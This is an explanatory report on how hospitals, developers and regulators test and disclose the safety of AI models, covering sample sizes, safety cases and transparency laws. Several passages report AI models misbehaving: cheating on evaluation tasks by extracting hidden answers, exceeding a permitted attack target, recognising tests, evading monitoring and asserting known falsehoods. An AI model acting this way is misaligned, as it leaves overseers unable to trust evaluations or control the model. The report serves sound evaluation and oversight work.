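Suppose 40 agencies each tested 100 of their own letters in this way. Pooling the 4,000 results would support a stronger claim than any agency could make alone, but the agencies would have to publish their separate results as well as the total. If the model failed on 10% of letters at one agency and never failed at the others, the total would be about 10 failures in 4,000, or 0.25%, and the agency with the serious problem would look as safe as the rest.

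### Testing the message assistant

The hospital group from the earlier example could combine these methods, starting by writing down the harms it cares about and how to recognise them. It might define an emergency as any message whose sender a doctor would want to see the same day. The Michigan study shows why this comes first, since a change of definition accounted for much of the difference between Epic's figure and the researchers'. Nurses, paediatricians and the staff who handle complaints can list the harms they have seen, but the vendor may also know of failures that have appeared only at other hospitals.

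Next, the hospital needs real messages. It could draw them at random from the past year, across all its clinics, but a random sample would include few rare cases. If a parent writes from a teenager's account in 1 of every 500 messages, a sample of 4,000 would contain only about eight such cases. To support its claim that fewer than 1 in 100 drafts in these cases reveal a secret, the hospital would need about 300 cases, all without a leak, and would have to sample about 150,000 messages to find them. A small hospital could wait years for that many messages, so it would have to write imitations or borrow cases from other hospitals.

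Testing on old messages also raises the problem that Michigan found in Epic's figures. The assistant reads the patient's record along with the message. If the record now contains a diagnosis made a week after the message, the assistant will look better at spotting emergencies than it is. The hospital has to show it the record as it stood when the message arrived. The vendor wrote the software that fetches the record, so the hospital may need the vendor's help to do this.

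The hospital then needs clinicians to mark the results blind. They should decide whether each message is an emergency before they learn what the assistant did, and they should judge drafts without knowing whether a person or a product wrote them, as the clinicians at the Mayo Clinic did. If two clinicians each spend two minutes on every message, 4,000 messages take about 267 hours in total, which costs $40,000 at $150 an hour.

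Careless marking could make the test unreliable. If the clinicians wrongly label 1% of harmless messages as emergencies, the assistant could appear to have missed almost 40 emergencies in a sample of 4,000. A third clinician should therefore settle every disagreement, and someone should recheck each apparent miss.

The hospital should fix its pass mark before it sees any results. A test of 600 messages is enough for its limit of five unflagged emergencies per thousand, but only if the assistant misses none, so many good products would fail. The table shows how many misses the hospital could allow while keeping the chance of passing an assistant that is exactly at the limit to 5% or less. The last column shows how often an assistant twice as good as required would pass:

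| Messages tested | Misses allowed | Chance that an assistant with 2.5 misses per thousand passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 22% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 4,000 | 12 | 79% |

A hospital that can test an assistant on only 600 messages would reject an adequate one almost four times out of five. It might be tempted to relax the pass mark after seeing the result, which would defeat the purpose of the test.

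An assistant that passes can move to a limited trial. It could first run silently, with its flags and drafts hidden from staff, so that its mistakes can't affect patients. Wong and colleagues ran the old sepsis model this way while the new one sent the alerts. They would have preferred to run both silently, but the hospitals needed a working alarm. A hospital buying its first assistant doesn't have this problem.

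After that, one clinic could use the assistant for real. This part of the trial would mainly test the staff. The hospital could plant 100 faulty drafts among the genuine ones, block the planted drafts from being sent, and count how many the nurses correct. The trial would reveal much less about missed emergencies, because someone has to reread the unflagged messages to find them. A nurse who rereads 400 of those messages would find only about two missed emergencies if the assistant were exactly at the hospital's limit.

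Finally, the hospital has to keep checking, since the developer may replace the model. It can save its test messages and rerun them at regular intervals. It doesn't have to pay for another 267 hours each time, because clinicians have already decided which messages are emergencies and a computer can compare the model's flags with their decisions. Checking the drafts costs more, because a new model may word nearly every one differently and a clinician has to read them to know whether the changes matter.

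### Buyers' objections

The hospital evidence suggests that buyers can mostly test a product without seeing inside it, though they often object that they can't. The Michigan researchers found the problem with the sepsis model by comparing its scores with their own patients' records, and banks can do the same with records of old loans. The objection is stronger when a buyer wants to know why a model fails, or whether it contains a weakness that no ordinary message would reveal.

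Some hospitals do lack the staff to test AI models. Independent hospitals are barely half as likely as members of larger systems to check most of their models. They also use less predictive AI, so some of them may be avoiding products that they can't check. But a hospital with too few staff to test an AI assistant may want one precisely because it would save staff time.

Buyers also complain that they repeat each other's work. If each of the 95 organisations using Epic's new sepsis model spent 267 hours testing it, the total would be more than 25,000 hours. Only some of that time would be wasted, because the right cut-off varied from 14 to 37 across just four health systems. The definitions, marking instructions and calculation software are worth sharing, but each hospital would still need to test the model on its own patients.

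The speed of updates is probably the most serious problem. Epic's second sepsis model came out in November 2022, and Wong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, more than three years later. That delay was tolerable because hospitals could keep using the version the researchers had tested. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro only months after Kimi K3. A three-year study of a language model would describe a model that few people still used, so buyers need tests they can repeat within days. They also need notice of updates so that they know when to repeat those tests.

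Contracts can rule out some tests. AI developers' terms commonly forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards or working out how it was built. These rules are aimed at criminals and competitors, but they could also stop a hospital from checking whether a patient can trick its AI assistant into revealing someone else's record. Some database companies' licences forbid customers from publishing performance tests without permission. Similar terms for AI models would leave each buyer to discover the same faults alone.

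These terms don't seem to explain why so many hospitals skip basic checks. Running real messages through the assistant and marking the answers is close to ordinary use, and the Michigan researchers published a damaging result about their own hospital's vendor. The restrictions matter more for tests that deliberately attack the assistant, and a hospital should get written permission for those before it signs the contract.

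### Developers' objections

Developers have reason to complain that buyers' methods are inconsistent. In Wong and colleagues' results for Michigan, the new sepsis model got 82% when they counted each hospital visit once, 75% when they tested whether each separate score predicted sepsis within four hours, and 72% when they extended that period to the whole stay. A buyer could report any of these as "the accuracy", so a developer with 500 customers could face 500 figures that nobody can compare.

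The four health systems used the same method and still got scores from 82% to 92%, so inconsistent methods don't explain every bad result. When a buyer reports an unexpectedly low figure, the developer should ask how the buyer calculated it, and then consider whether the model really is worse for that buyer.

The complaint about questionnaires is plausible too. Banks now face questions about AI from federal and state examiners, and they will pass the ones they can't answer on to the developer. If 500 customers each send 200 questions, the developer has to write 100,000 answers, most of them nearly identical. A standard set of answers would remove most of this work, and published lists, such as the one for state examiners, make that set easier to write. The developer would still have to answer questions about a particular use, such as which parts of a patient's record the assistant receives.

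If a buyer's test questions and answers end up in the next model's training data, that model may score well because it has seen the answers. Developers worry about such leaks, and buyers should worry even more, since they would be the ones misled. The privacy of a hospital's messages gives some protection, unless the vendor keeps the test messages and later trains on them.

In the sepsis study, the hospitals trained the new model on past patients, and Wong and colleagues avoided the problem by testing it on patients who arrived afterwards, whose records could not have been in the training data. The hospital group could do the same by adding a few hundred new messages each time it repeats its test. If the assistant did much better on the old messages than on the new ones, the group would have reason to suspect that the old ones had leaked into the training data.

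## What developers' own evaluations can prove

A hospital can test whether its message assistant spots emergencies, but it has no sensible way to test whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can test for that before anyone else has the model, and much of what the public knows about such dangers comes from developers' tests of their own products.

### From training to release

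Developers' methods differ, but most of them do four things before a release:

1. They measure what the model can do. They often switch off its safeguards for this, because a refusal doesn't reveal whether the model knew the answer.
2. They ask experts to provoke harmful behaviour, for example by disguising a forbidden request. The industry calls this red teaming.
3. They switch the safeguards back on and test whether these stop the harmful answers.
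4. Senior staff compare the results with the company's safety framework and decide whether to release the model.

The framework gives testers something specific to look for. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before the company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI tested Astra with automated tasks and human experts, and built a new benchmark because it worried that older ones had leaked into the training data.

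OpenAI released Astra even though it had reached the Critical level. This was consistent with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in which the thresholds trigger safeguards but don't forbid a release. A model that reaches the lower threshold, "High", can't go on sale until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development.

Testers also have to decide how much reasoning the model should use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest reasoning setting in use, because most people use the model that way. It runs capability tests at the highest setting to find the most the model can do. Both choices make sense, but the safety scores may not apply to a hospital that runs the model at a high setting.

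### One claim in the GPT-6.2 system card

Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, OpenAI had to conclude under its own framework that the model would not create too great a risk of severe biological harm.

A model reaches the High threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice cause biological harm, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has one set of tests for this threshold, a second for the Critical threshold above it, and a third for information only. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports that the new model did slightly worse than earlier ones on the High tests and slightly better, on balance, on the Critical ones. OpenAI concluded that the model had reached High but not Critical. Mowshowitz thinks this is probably right but isn't confident.

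Some of the tests are too small to measure a model's success rate precisely. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of an exploratory test, Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis. OpenAI used 21 results that seven academics had not yet published, so the model could not have read the answers. If a model predicted 15 of 21 such results correctly, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 50%, the rate expected from guessing, to 86%.

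Since the model had reached High, OpenAI could not argue that the model was unable to help a novice, so the claim depended on the safeguards. These have two layers. The model should refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters should catch what it doesn't refuse. On October 26, OpenAI gave an early version to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening when the filters were off. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test. Versions with all the safeguards on had refused these requests throughout.

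The first layer still matters when the second one works. If each layer misses 1 dangerous request in 100, and their misses are independent, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both, compared with 1 in 100 without the first layer. SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and the model went on sale four days later.

The last step in this chain, OpenAI's judgment that it had "sufficiently minimized" the risk, is the hardest to check. The tests can show that a version refused every request on a list, but OpenAI's standard doesn't specify a probability of harm. The improved score is also slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the same test had prompted the repair. A new test would better show whether the model had improved generally or only on similar requests.

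### The parts of a safety case

A safety case forces a company to write out the steps between its test results and its conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces the format to industries such as energy and transport, where safety used to mean following design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules didn't encourage companies to assess the safety of a whole system.

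A safety case has four main parts:

- The claim states what the developer wants to show. In a sample by Buhl and colleagues, it is that the chance of the system causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below 1 in 10 million per year.
- The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.
- The evidence includes test results, experts' reports and forecasts.
- The assumptions state when the argument holds. In the sample, the developer allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and in the software around it, and must write a new case after that.

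A safety case puts the burden of persuasion on the developer, because the reader should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. It also requires more than showing that the developer followed its safety framework. The developer must justify the framework itself, for example by explaining why a model just below a threshold is safe enough to sell.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four arguments that a developer could make:

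| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting |
| Control | It could, but the safeguards prevent it |
| Trustworthiness | It could, but it reliably behaves as intended |
| Deference | AI advisers that are at least as credible as human experts judge it safe |

They expected developers to move down this list as models improved, and the leading companies have largely taken the first step. OpenAI relies on control arguments for hacking and for helping novices in biology. Anthropic does something similar with two products that share one underlying model. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos. Claiming that "the model" is safe would make little sense, because the same model needs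 different safeguards for different customers. Developers still use inability arguments mainly at the higher thresholds, such as Critical in biology.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a full safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developer didn't intend, contains eight numbered claims, a list of ways the argument could be wrong, and a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed the section in October.

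Anthropic, for example, considers it "very unlikely" that a model has severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout its behaviour. It supports this with four lines of evidence, each of which suggests only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Weak evidence can add up to a strong conclusion if the pieces are independent. Suppose the initial estimate is a 1 in 5 chance of hidden misalignment, and each line of evidence is three times as likely to appear if there is none. Four independent lines reduce the chance to about 0.3%. If all four depend on the same tests, and the model can behave well on those tests despite being misaligned, they count as roughly one line and the chance is still about 8%.

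Buhl and colleagues acknowledge an older criticism that safety cases create false confidence because good ones are very hard to write or review. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but there is little evidence either way. Clymer and colleagues suggest that someone should also write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, as a prosecutor would.

### A small safety case and its weakest link

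Suppose a developer sells a small, cheap model that vendors put in products such as message assistants. It wants to show that the model gives no meaningful help to someone trying to break into a hospital's computer network. A short safety case might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A week's access to the model raises an untrained person's chance of breaking in by less than 5 percentage points |
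| Assumptions | Hospital networks resemble the practice network, and the case expires after six months |
| Argument, step 1 | Experts have identified the main ways into such a network |
| Step 2 | The practice network requires the same skills |
| Step 3 | The model lacks those skills, even after training on worked examples |
| Step 4 | Untrained people with the model hardly ever succeed |
| Step 5 | Criminals will not get much more out of the model than the testers did |
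| Evidence | The experts' list, the model's test scores, and a trial in which 60 volunteers used the model for a week and none broke in |

The calculation in step 4 is correct. The formula for trials without failures applies here, counting a volunteer's success as a failure, so 60 unsuccessful volunteers rule out a success rate above about 5%. The model can't have raised the success rate by more than the rate itself, so the developer doesn't need a comparison group without the model.

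Step 5 is the weakest step. Clymer and colleagues say it could be difficult to justify, because testers are unlikely to think of every strategy. For example, someone may write software that lets the model plan, remember its mistakes and use other tools. The developer could argue that such improvements will be small, or promise to watch for them and repeat the tests. That promise is of little use if the developer has published the model's weights.

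A reader could also accept every step and still worry. If the true increase were 2 percentage points, the claim would be correct, but 1,000 criminals using the model would break into about 20 more networks. The developer chose a limit that 60 volunteers could test, and hospitals may not have chosen the same one.

### The developer chooses the conditions

The software around a model can greatly change its score. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by putting a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, using a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these results from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test.

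Both numbers are valid, but the standard set-up is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one better shows what the model can do with the right help. A hospital should ask which set-up is closer to the product it is buying. Someone worried about misuse should look at the higher figure, from the adapted set-up, because a criminal can adapt the software too. If OpenAI had tested for a dangerous skill using only the standard set-up, it would have missed almost a third of what the model could do.

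A developer gains from a high score in an advertisement but from a low score in a test of dangerous abilities. One way to check its good faith is to see whether it tries as hard to get high scores in tests of dangerous abilities as in the tests it advertises. OpenAI's rule of using the highest reasoning setting for capability tests is some evidence of good faith.

Evaluators also choose what counts as success. METR (2026) tried to measure how well OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled software tasks and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software.

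If a model completes 60 of 100 tasks, 15 of them by cheating, a tester could report 60% by counting cheating as success, 45% by counting it as failure, or 53% (45 of 85) by excluding those 15 tasks. In a test of dangerous abilities, counting cheating as failure might understate the danger, because a model that found a shortcut may also have been able to do the task properly.

A developer can also repeat a test until the model passes. A product that is exactly at the hospital's limit for missed emergencies has at most a 5% chance of passing the hospital's test by luck. If a developer ran five independent tests like this and published the best result, the chance would be up to 23%. This can happen without any dishonesty, because engineers normally run a test, change something and run it again, and they may not keep count.

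Developers' evaluations can also be wrong because of simple mistakes. After releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI corrected some of its scores on health tests because of a misconfiguration. It rightly recorded this in a public change log, but a vendor of medical products could already have chosen the model based on the original scores.

### When a test finds nothing

Finding a danger usually settles whether it exists. Finding none could mean that the model is harmless or that the testers weren't good enough, and the difference can be large. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous before anyone tests it, and that testers never raise a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance depends on how good the testers are:

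| Chance that testers would find a real danger | Chance that the model is dangerous after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 4.8% |
| 95% | 1.2% |

In the earlier example, a decision-maker should block any model with more than a 4.8% chance of being unsafe. If testers who detect 80% of real dangers find none, the model's chance of being unsafe is right at that threshold. If the testers detect a smaller share, finding no dangers would not be enough to justify a release.

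A developer can estimate how good its testers are by giving them a model that other staff have trained to have a problem, much as the hospital could plant faulty drafts to test its nurses. But the problems staff think to plant may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

Tests can also fall behind the models. In September 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached the first of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons but not the second. The first concerns help for people with basic technical training, and the second concerns whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the newest automated test for the second threshold, an RNA sequence design task, dated from the release of Claude Opus 4.8 in May. A four-month-old test may still be good, but one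 that was hard for an earlier model may no longer distinguish later models from experts.

Clean results are also less convincing when a model recognises that it is being tested, though this mainly affects evidence of good behaviour. OpenAI reports more signs of test recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists as a limitation the possibility that it is more common than Anthropic believes. Bengio and colleagues add that models now also exploit loopholes in tests more often, so a good score can hide a lack of ability as well as a danger.

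Real events sometimes show that a developer was too confident. Anthropic had called the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models "very low", but its September system card called it "low". The company had become less certain after disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests.

### The seller as judge

The company that judges the evidence also profits from the release, which is a conflict of interest even if the people judging are careful and honest. At OpenAI, for example, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, oversees the safety framework and recommends safeguards.

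The problem doesn't depend on dishonesty. Take the same costs as before, 100 for wrongly releasing an unsafe model and 5 for wrongly blocking a safe one. These are costs to everyone. Suppose the developer would bear only 20 of the 100, because most of the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose also that blocking a safe model would cost the developer 15, because its customers would go to a rival. If *p* is the chance that the model is unsafe, the developer loses:

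- 20 × *p* on average if it releases the model
- 15 × (1 − *p*) on average if it blocks the model

The two are equal when *p* is 15/35, or about 43%. A developer that considered only its own losses would release a model with a 40% chance of being unsafe. A decision-maker who considered everyone's losses would release one only if that chance was below 4.8%, even if they agreed completely with the developer about the test results.

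If the law made the developer pay for all the harm, the developer's threshold would fall to 15/115, or about 13%. That is much better but still too high, because it loses more from a delay than society does.

The developer also sets the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* included an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, a month before the company assessed Mythos 5.1. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since companies are still learning how to define these dangers. But an outsider has to work out whether a company moved a threshold because it understood the risk better or because its models were getting close to the old threshold.

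A developer can treat doubt differently from one model to the next. When Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it chose caution, but in 2026 it placed Mythos 5.1 below the second weapons threshold despite some uncertainty. There may have been much less doubt about Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic itself decided in both cases how much doubt to accept.

*The Conscience Fallacy* bases a more basic objection on an international standard, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable under society's current values. Staying within a developer's own thresholds therefore shows that the company controls its model as it intended, but not that society would accept the remaining risk. Meta, for instance, commits to going ahead only if catastrophic risks are within levels that Meta itself judges acceptable.

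Critics also dispute some conclusions developers draw from their results. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* argues that OpenAI did not justify several claims about what Astra can't do, such as hide messages in ordinary-looking text. It also argues that some behaviour OpenAI presented as good news might be a warning sign. Critics can challenge such claims more easily when a developer publishes its reasoning, which is a reason to publish system cards even when their conclusions are doubtful.

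### Developers' replies

Developers can argue that they know the model better than any outsider. They can compare it with unreleased versions and examine how it changed during training. Outsiders can do some of this only if the developer lets them. This is a strong reason for developers to run the tests, but a weaker reason for them to make the final judgment about the results.

Internal tests are also the fastest. SecureBio had less than three weeks between receiving GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, while OpenAI's staff could test it throughout. If a model becomes dangerous during training, the developer has to notice, because there is nothing yet to send to an outsider. A developer can also quickly turn an incident into a new test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built, informed by an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, to check whether a model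 facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. How reassuring that is depends on the number of attempts. If there were 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

The third reply is that a company caught making false claims would lose customers and could face lawsuits or penalties, including under laws that now require some developers to publish their frameworks and follow them. Developers do publish unwelcome results. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading some kinds of monitoring. It also disclosed that it had found both new models easier to trick and had then changed when they refuse requests.

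The threat of punishment deters false claims only if someone can discover that they are false. A hospital would soon notice if a model took an hour to reply, but investigators might never trace a biological attack to a particular model. A developer that runs weak tests and reports the results accurately has not made a false claim, so reputation and law discourage lying much more than they encourage difficult tests.

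### Which claims need no outside check

A developer's claims are easiest to accept when they go against its interest. If OpenAI concludes that a model has reached a danger threshold, it has to pay for safeguards and may lose customers whose harmless requests the safeguards block. The company can act on that conclusion without anyone else repeating the tests. But such an admission can also serve as advertising. OpenAI boasted in its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

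Internal tests can support claims that a buyer could easily check, such as how fast a model replies or how often it makes errors on a specified kind of message. Most buyers won't check, but a developer can't know which ones will, so it has a reason to report accurately. Internal tests can also support a narrow statement about what happened, such as "this version refused all 1,000 of these requests", if the developer gives the version, the settings and the number of attempts.

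Developers' own evaluations can't prove that a model lacks a catastrophic ability, or that its safeguards will stop people determined to get past them. A clean result is only as reliable as the testers, and the developer has a reason to be satisfied too early. The evaluations also can't prove that the remaining risk is acceptable, because no test can determine how much risk other people should bear.

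## What transparency would require

A demand for transparency is too vague unless it specifies what the developer must disclose, to whom, and what the recipient can check with it. Otherwise, a developer could publish a 300-page system card and still leave the hospital unable to check anything about its message assistant. A more specific demand might be for the assistant's error rates on each kind of message, in enough detail for the hospital to recalculate them for its own patients.

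### Readers and levels of detail

Different readers need different information. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) notes that test scores may help customers and researchers but mean little to most investors or policymakers. It borrows a rule from financial reporting, under which information is material if leaving it out could change the reader's decision. By that rule, the hospital needs to know whether anyone tested the model on elderly patients' messages, but not how many chips trained it.

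The amount of detail determines how much the reader has to take on trust:

- A published result is only a score, such as "12 emergencies unflagged in 4,000 messages". The hospital can compare it with its own limit but can't check it.
- A reproducible result comes with the test questions, instructions, settings and marking rules, so someone else can repeat the test.
- Access to the evidence means seeing the model's answers, the clinicians' marks and any runs that the developer left out of its report.

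A reproducible result can still be misleading, because repeating a test also repeats its flaws, such as too narrow a definition of "emergency" or questions that were in the model's training data.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and found that 96.5% of the scores lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one organisation had reported a score. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of the missing settings may be in documents outside the collection, but a buyer would have to find them.

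### A specimen disclosure

Suppose the developer wants the hospital group to rely on a claim about missed emergencies. A single page could contain most of what the hospital needs. Everything in this specimen is invented:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model leaves no more than 5 emergencies unflagged per 1,000 messages |
| Version | Small model, release of October 1, 2026, lowest reasoning setting |
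| Intended use | Flagging and drafting replies to messages from adult patients, with a clinician reading every draft |
| Excluded uses | Accounts of patients under 18; sending replies that nobody has read |
| Test design | 4,000 messages drawn at random from three hospital groups; two clinicians marked each one blind; "emergency" means that a doctor would want to see the patient the same day |
| Overall result | 160 emergencies, of which the model missed 12 (3 per 1,000 messages; the true rate could be as high as 4.9); it flagged 520 messages in total |
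| Patients under 75 | 6 missed in 3,600 messages (1.7 per 1,000) |
| Patients 75 and over | 6 missed in 400 messages (15 per 1,000) |
| Safeguards during the test | Standard filter on; it blocked 3 emergency messages about self-harm, which count as missed |
| Known flaws | Misses more emergencies when told to keep replies short |
| Changes | 60 days' notice before any change to the model or filter; these results lapse on the day of the change |
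| Withheld | Patients' messages, for privacy; the filter's rules, for security |

The hospital can use the version to check whether the results apply to the product it is buying. If the vendor uses a different release or reasoning setting, the hospital should treat the page as weak evidence.

The hospital can see from the intended and excluded uses where it has no evidence. Here the developer makes no claim about parents who write from a teenager's account, so the hospital would have to either keep those accounts away from the assistant or find about 300 such cases and run its own test on them.

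Knowing how a test was designed lets the hospital judge whether the score measures what it cares about. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a case where the design made a big difference. OpenAI reported that its o3 model scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, the same as the earlier o1, when the models had to pick one correct answer to each question. When the test's makers had both models identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement that the easier version had hidden.

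The separate results by age could change the hospital's decision. Only a tenth of the developer's test messages came from patients aged 75 and over. If half of the hospital's messages do, the same reweighting as for easy and hard messages gives about 8.3 missed emergencies per 1,000 messages, which is over its limit of five. But the estimate for these patients is based on only six misses, so their true rate could be anywhere from about 6 to 32 per 1,000. At the low end, the hospital would be within its limit. The hospital can't decide from the page alone whether to buy the assistant, but it can see that it should spend its own testing budget on older patients' messages.

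The hospital also needs to know which safeguards were on and how the developer counted blocked messages. If the developer had dropped the three self-harm messages from its count, it could have reported nine misses instead of twelve. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes a similar choice faced by independent testers of that model. Anthropic's safeguards refused some test questions, and a tester could count each refusal as a failure or send the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some tried to measure Fable alone, while others scored whatever a user would receive. The second method suits the hospital better because its patients deal with the whole system.

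Knowing a model's flaws also helps the vendor. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that the model was less honest under pressure than the company's other recent models. It more often went along with standing instructions to assert things it knew to be false. A vendor that read this would have a reason to remove any instruction to say something that might be untrue, such as telling patients that a doctor has already seen their message.

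Transparency would require notice before a model changes, because a customer may read a change log only after the change. The log in the system card for Claude Fable 5 records that Anthropic replaced a safeguard covering work on advanced language models with one that passes such requests to an Opus model. That change hardly matters to a hospital, but a similar change to a self-harm filter might. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reports that developers rarely update their documentation after major changes to a model, and that hospitals are among the institutions that can't see what changed between versions. With 60 days' notice, the hospital could rerun its saved messages on the new version before any patient depended on it.

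The specimen page covers only the model, tested with one set of instructions. The vendor would need to supply a similar page for the finished assistant, but few seem to do anything like this. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 AI agents, only four of which had a system card for the agent itself.

### What the law makes developers disclose

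Article 53 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to serving buyers. Since August 2025, it has required developers of new general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that intend to build on them. The documentation must help those firms understand what the model can and can't do, and the developer must keep it up to date. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the policy on acceptable use
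- the release date, the licence, and the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the formats of inputs and outputs, and the tools needed to integrate the model
- the type and origin of the training data

The annex doesn't list test results. Article 53 requires developers to record those in a separate technical file, which the EU's AI Office and national authorities can request. The vendor of the message assistant would therefore have a right to the number of parameters, which it hardly needs, but no explicit right to an error rate. The hospital would have no right to either unless it built the assistant itself. Open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Act presumes a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

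California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires reports meant for readers other than buyers. In the law's findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) quotes, the legislature says that reporting should inform "the government and the public". Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and, with each new or substantially modified model, a report covering its intended uses, any restrictions, and a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A hospital could learn from such a report whether the developer had considered biological weapons, but probably not how often the model misses a heart attack.

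New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. As later amended, the act closely follows California's law and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

| Disclosure | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU: Annex XII documentation | Firms building on the model | In force |
| EU: technical file with test results | Authorities, on request | In force |
| SB 53: frameworks and model reports | The public | In force |
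| SB 53: reports of serious safety incidents | The state government | In force |
| RAISE Act: frameworks and model reports | The public | Starts in January 2027 |
| RAISE Act: reports of serious safety incidents | The state government | Starts in January 2027 |

Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argues in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that other states should copy these laws rather than vary them, because a patchwork of rules would confuse consumers and take money away from safety work, especially at small companies. Illinois has already added independent checks of key disclosures. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill cited in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), also covers independent evaluation.

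None of these laws would produce the specimen page. The EU's law directs information to the right reader but doesn't require the results. The American laws make some results public, but only those concerning disasters. A hospital that wants error rates has to ask for them in its contract.

### What developers publish

The best measure of current practice is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their flagship models. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could respond before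 the scores became final, which raised the average by almost 10 points.

The final average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average had risen from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. The fall in 2025 may overstate the drop in disclosure, because 55 of the questions were new and the researchers had made others stricter. But there is other evidence of a decline. For instance, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and the share of companies agreeing to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

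Several of the questions correspond to lines in the specimen:

| Information disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between training data and test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 1 |
| Measurements of how well safeguards work | 3 |
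| A change log | 13 |

Companies usually publish the score and omit what a buyer would need to check it. They all keep a change log, but at least six don't explain how they number and retire versions, so a vendor may struggle to tell which version it is using.

The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the economic argument that sellers disclose more when buyers count silence against them, but the index includes only four such companies, and they may differ from the rest in other ways. The index also measures disclosure rather than safety, so a company could get full marks for publishing very poor safety results.

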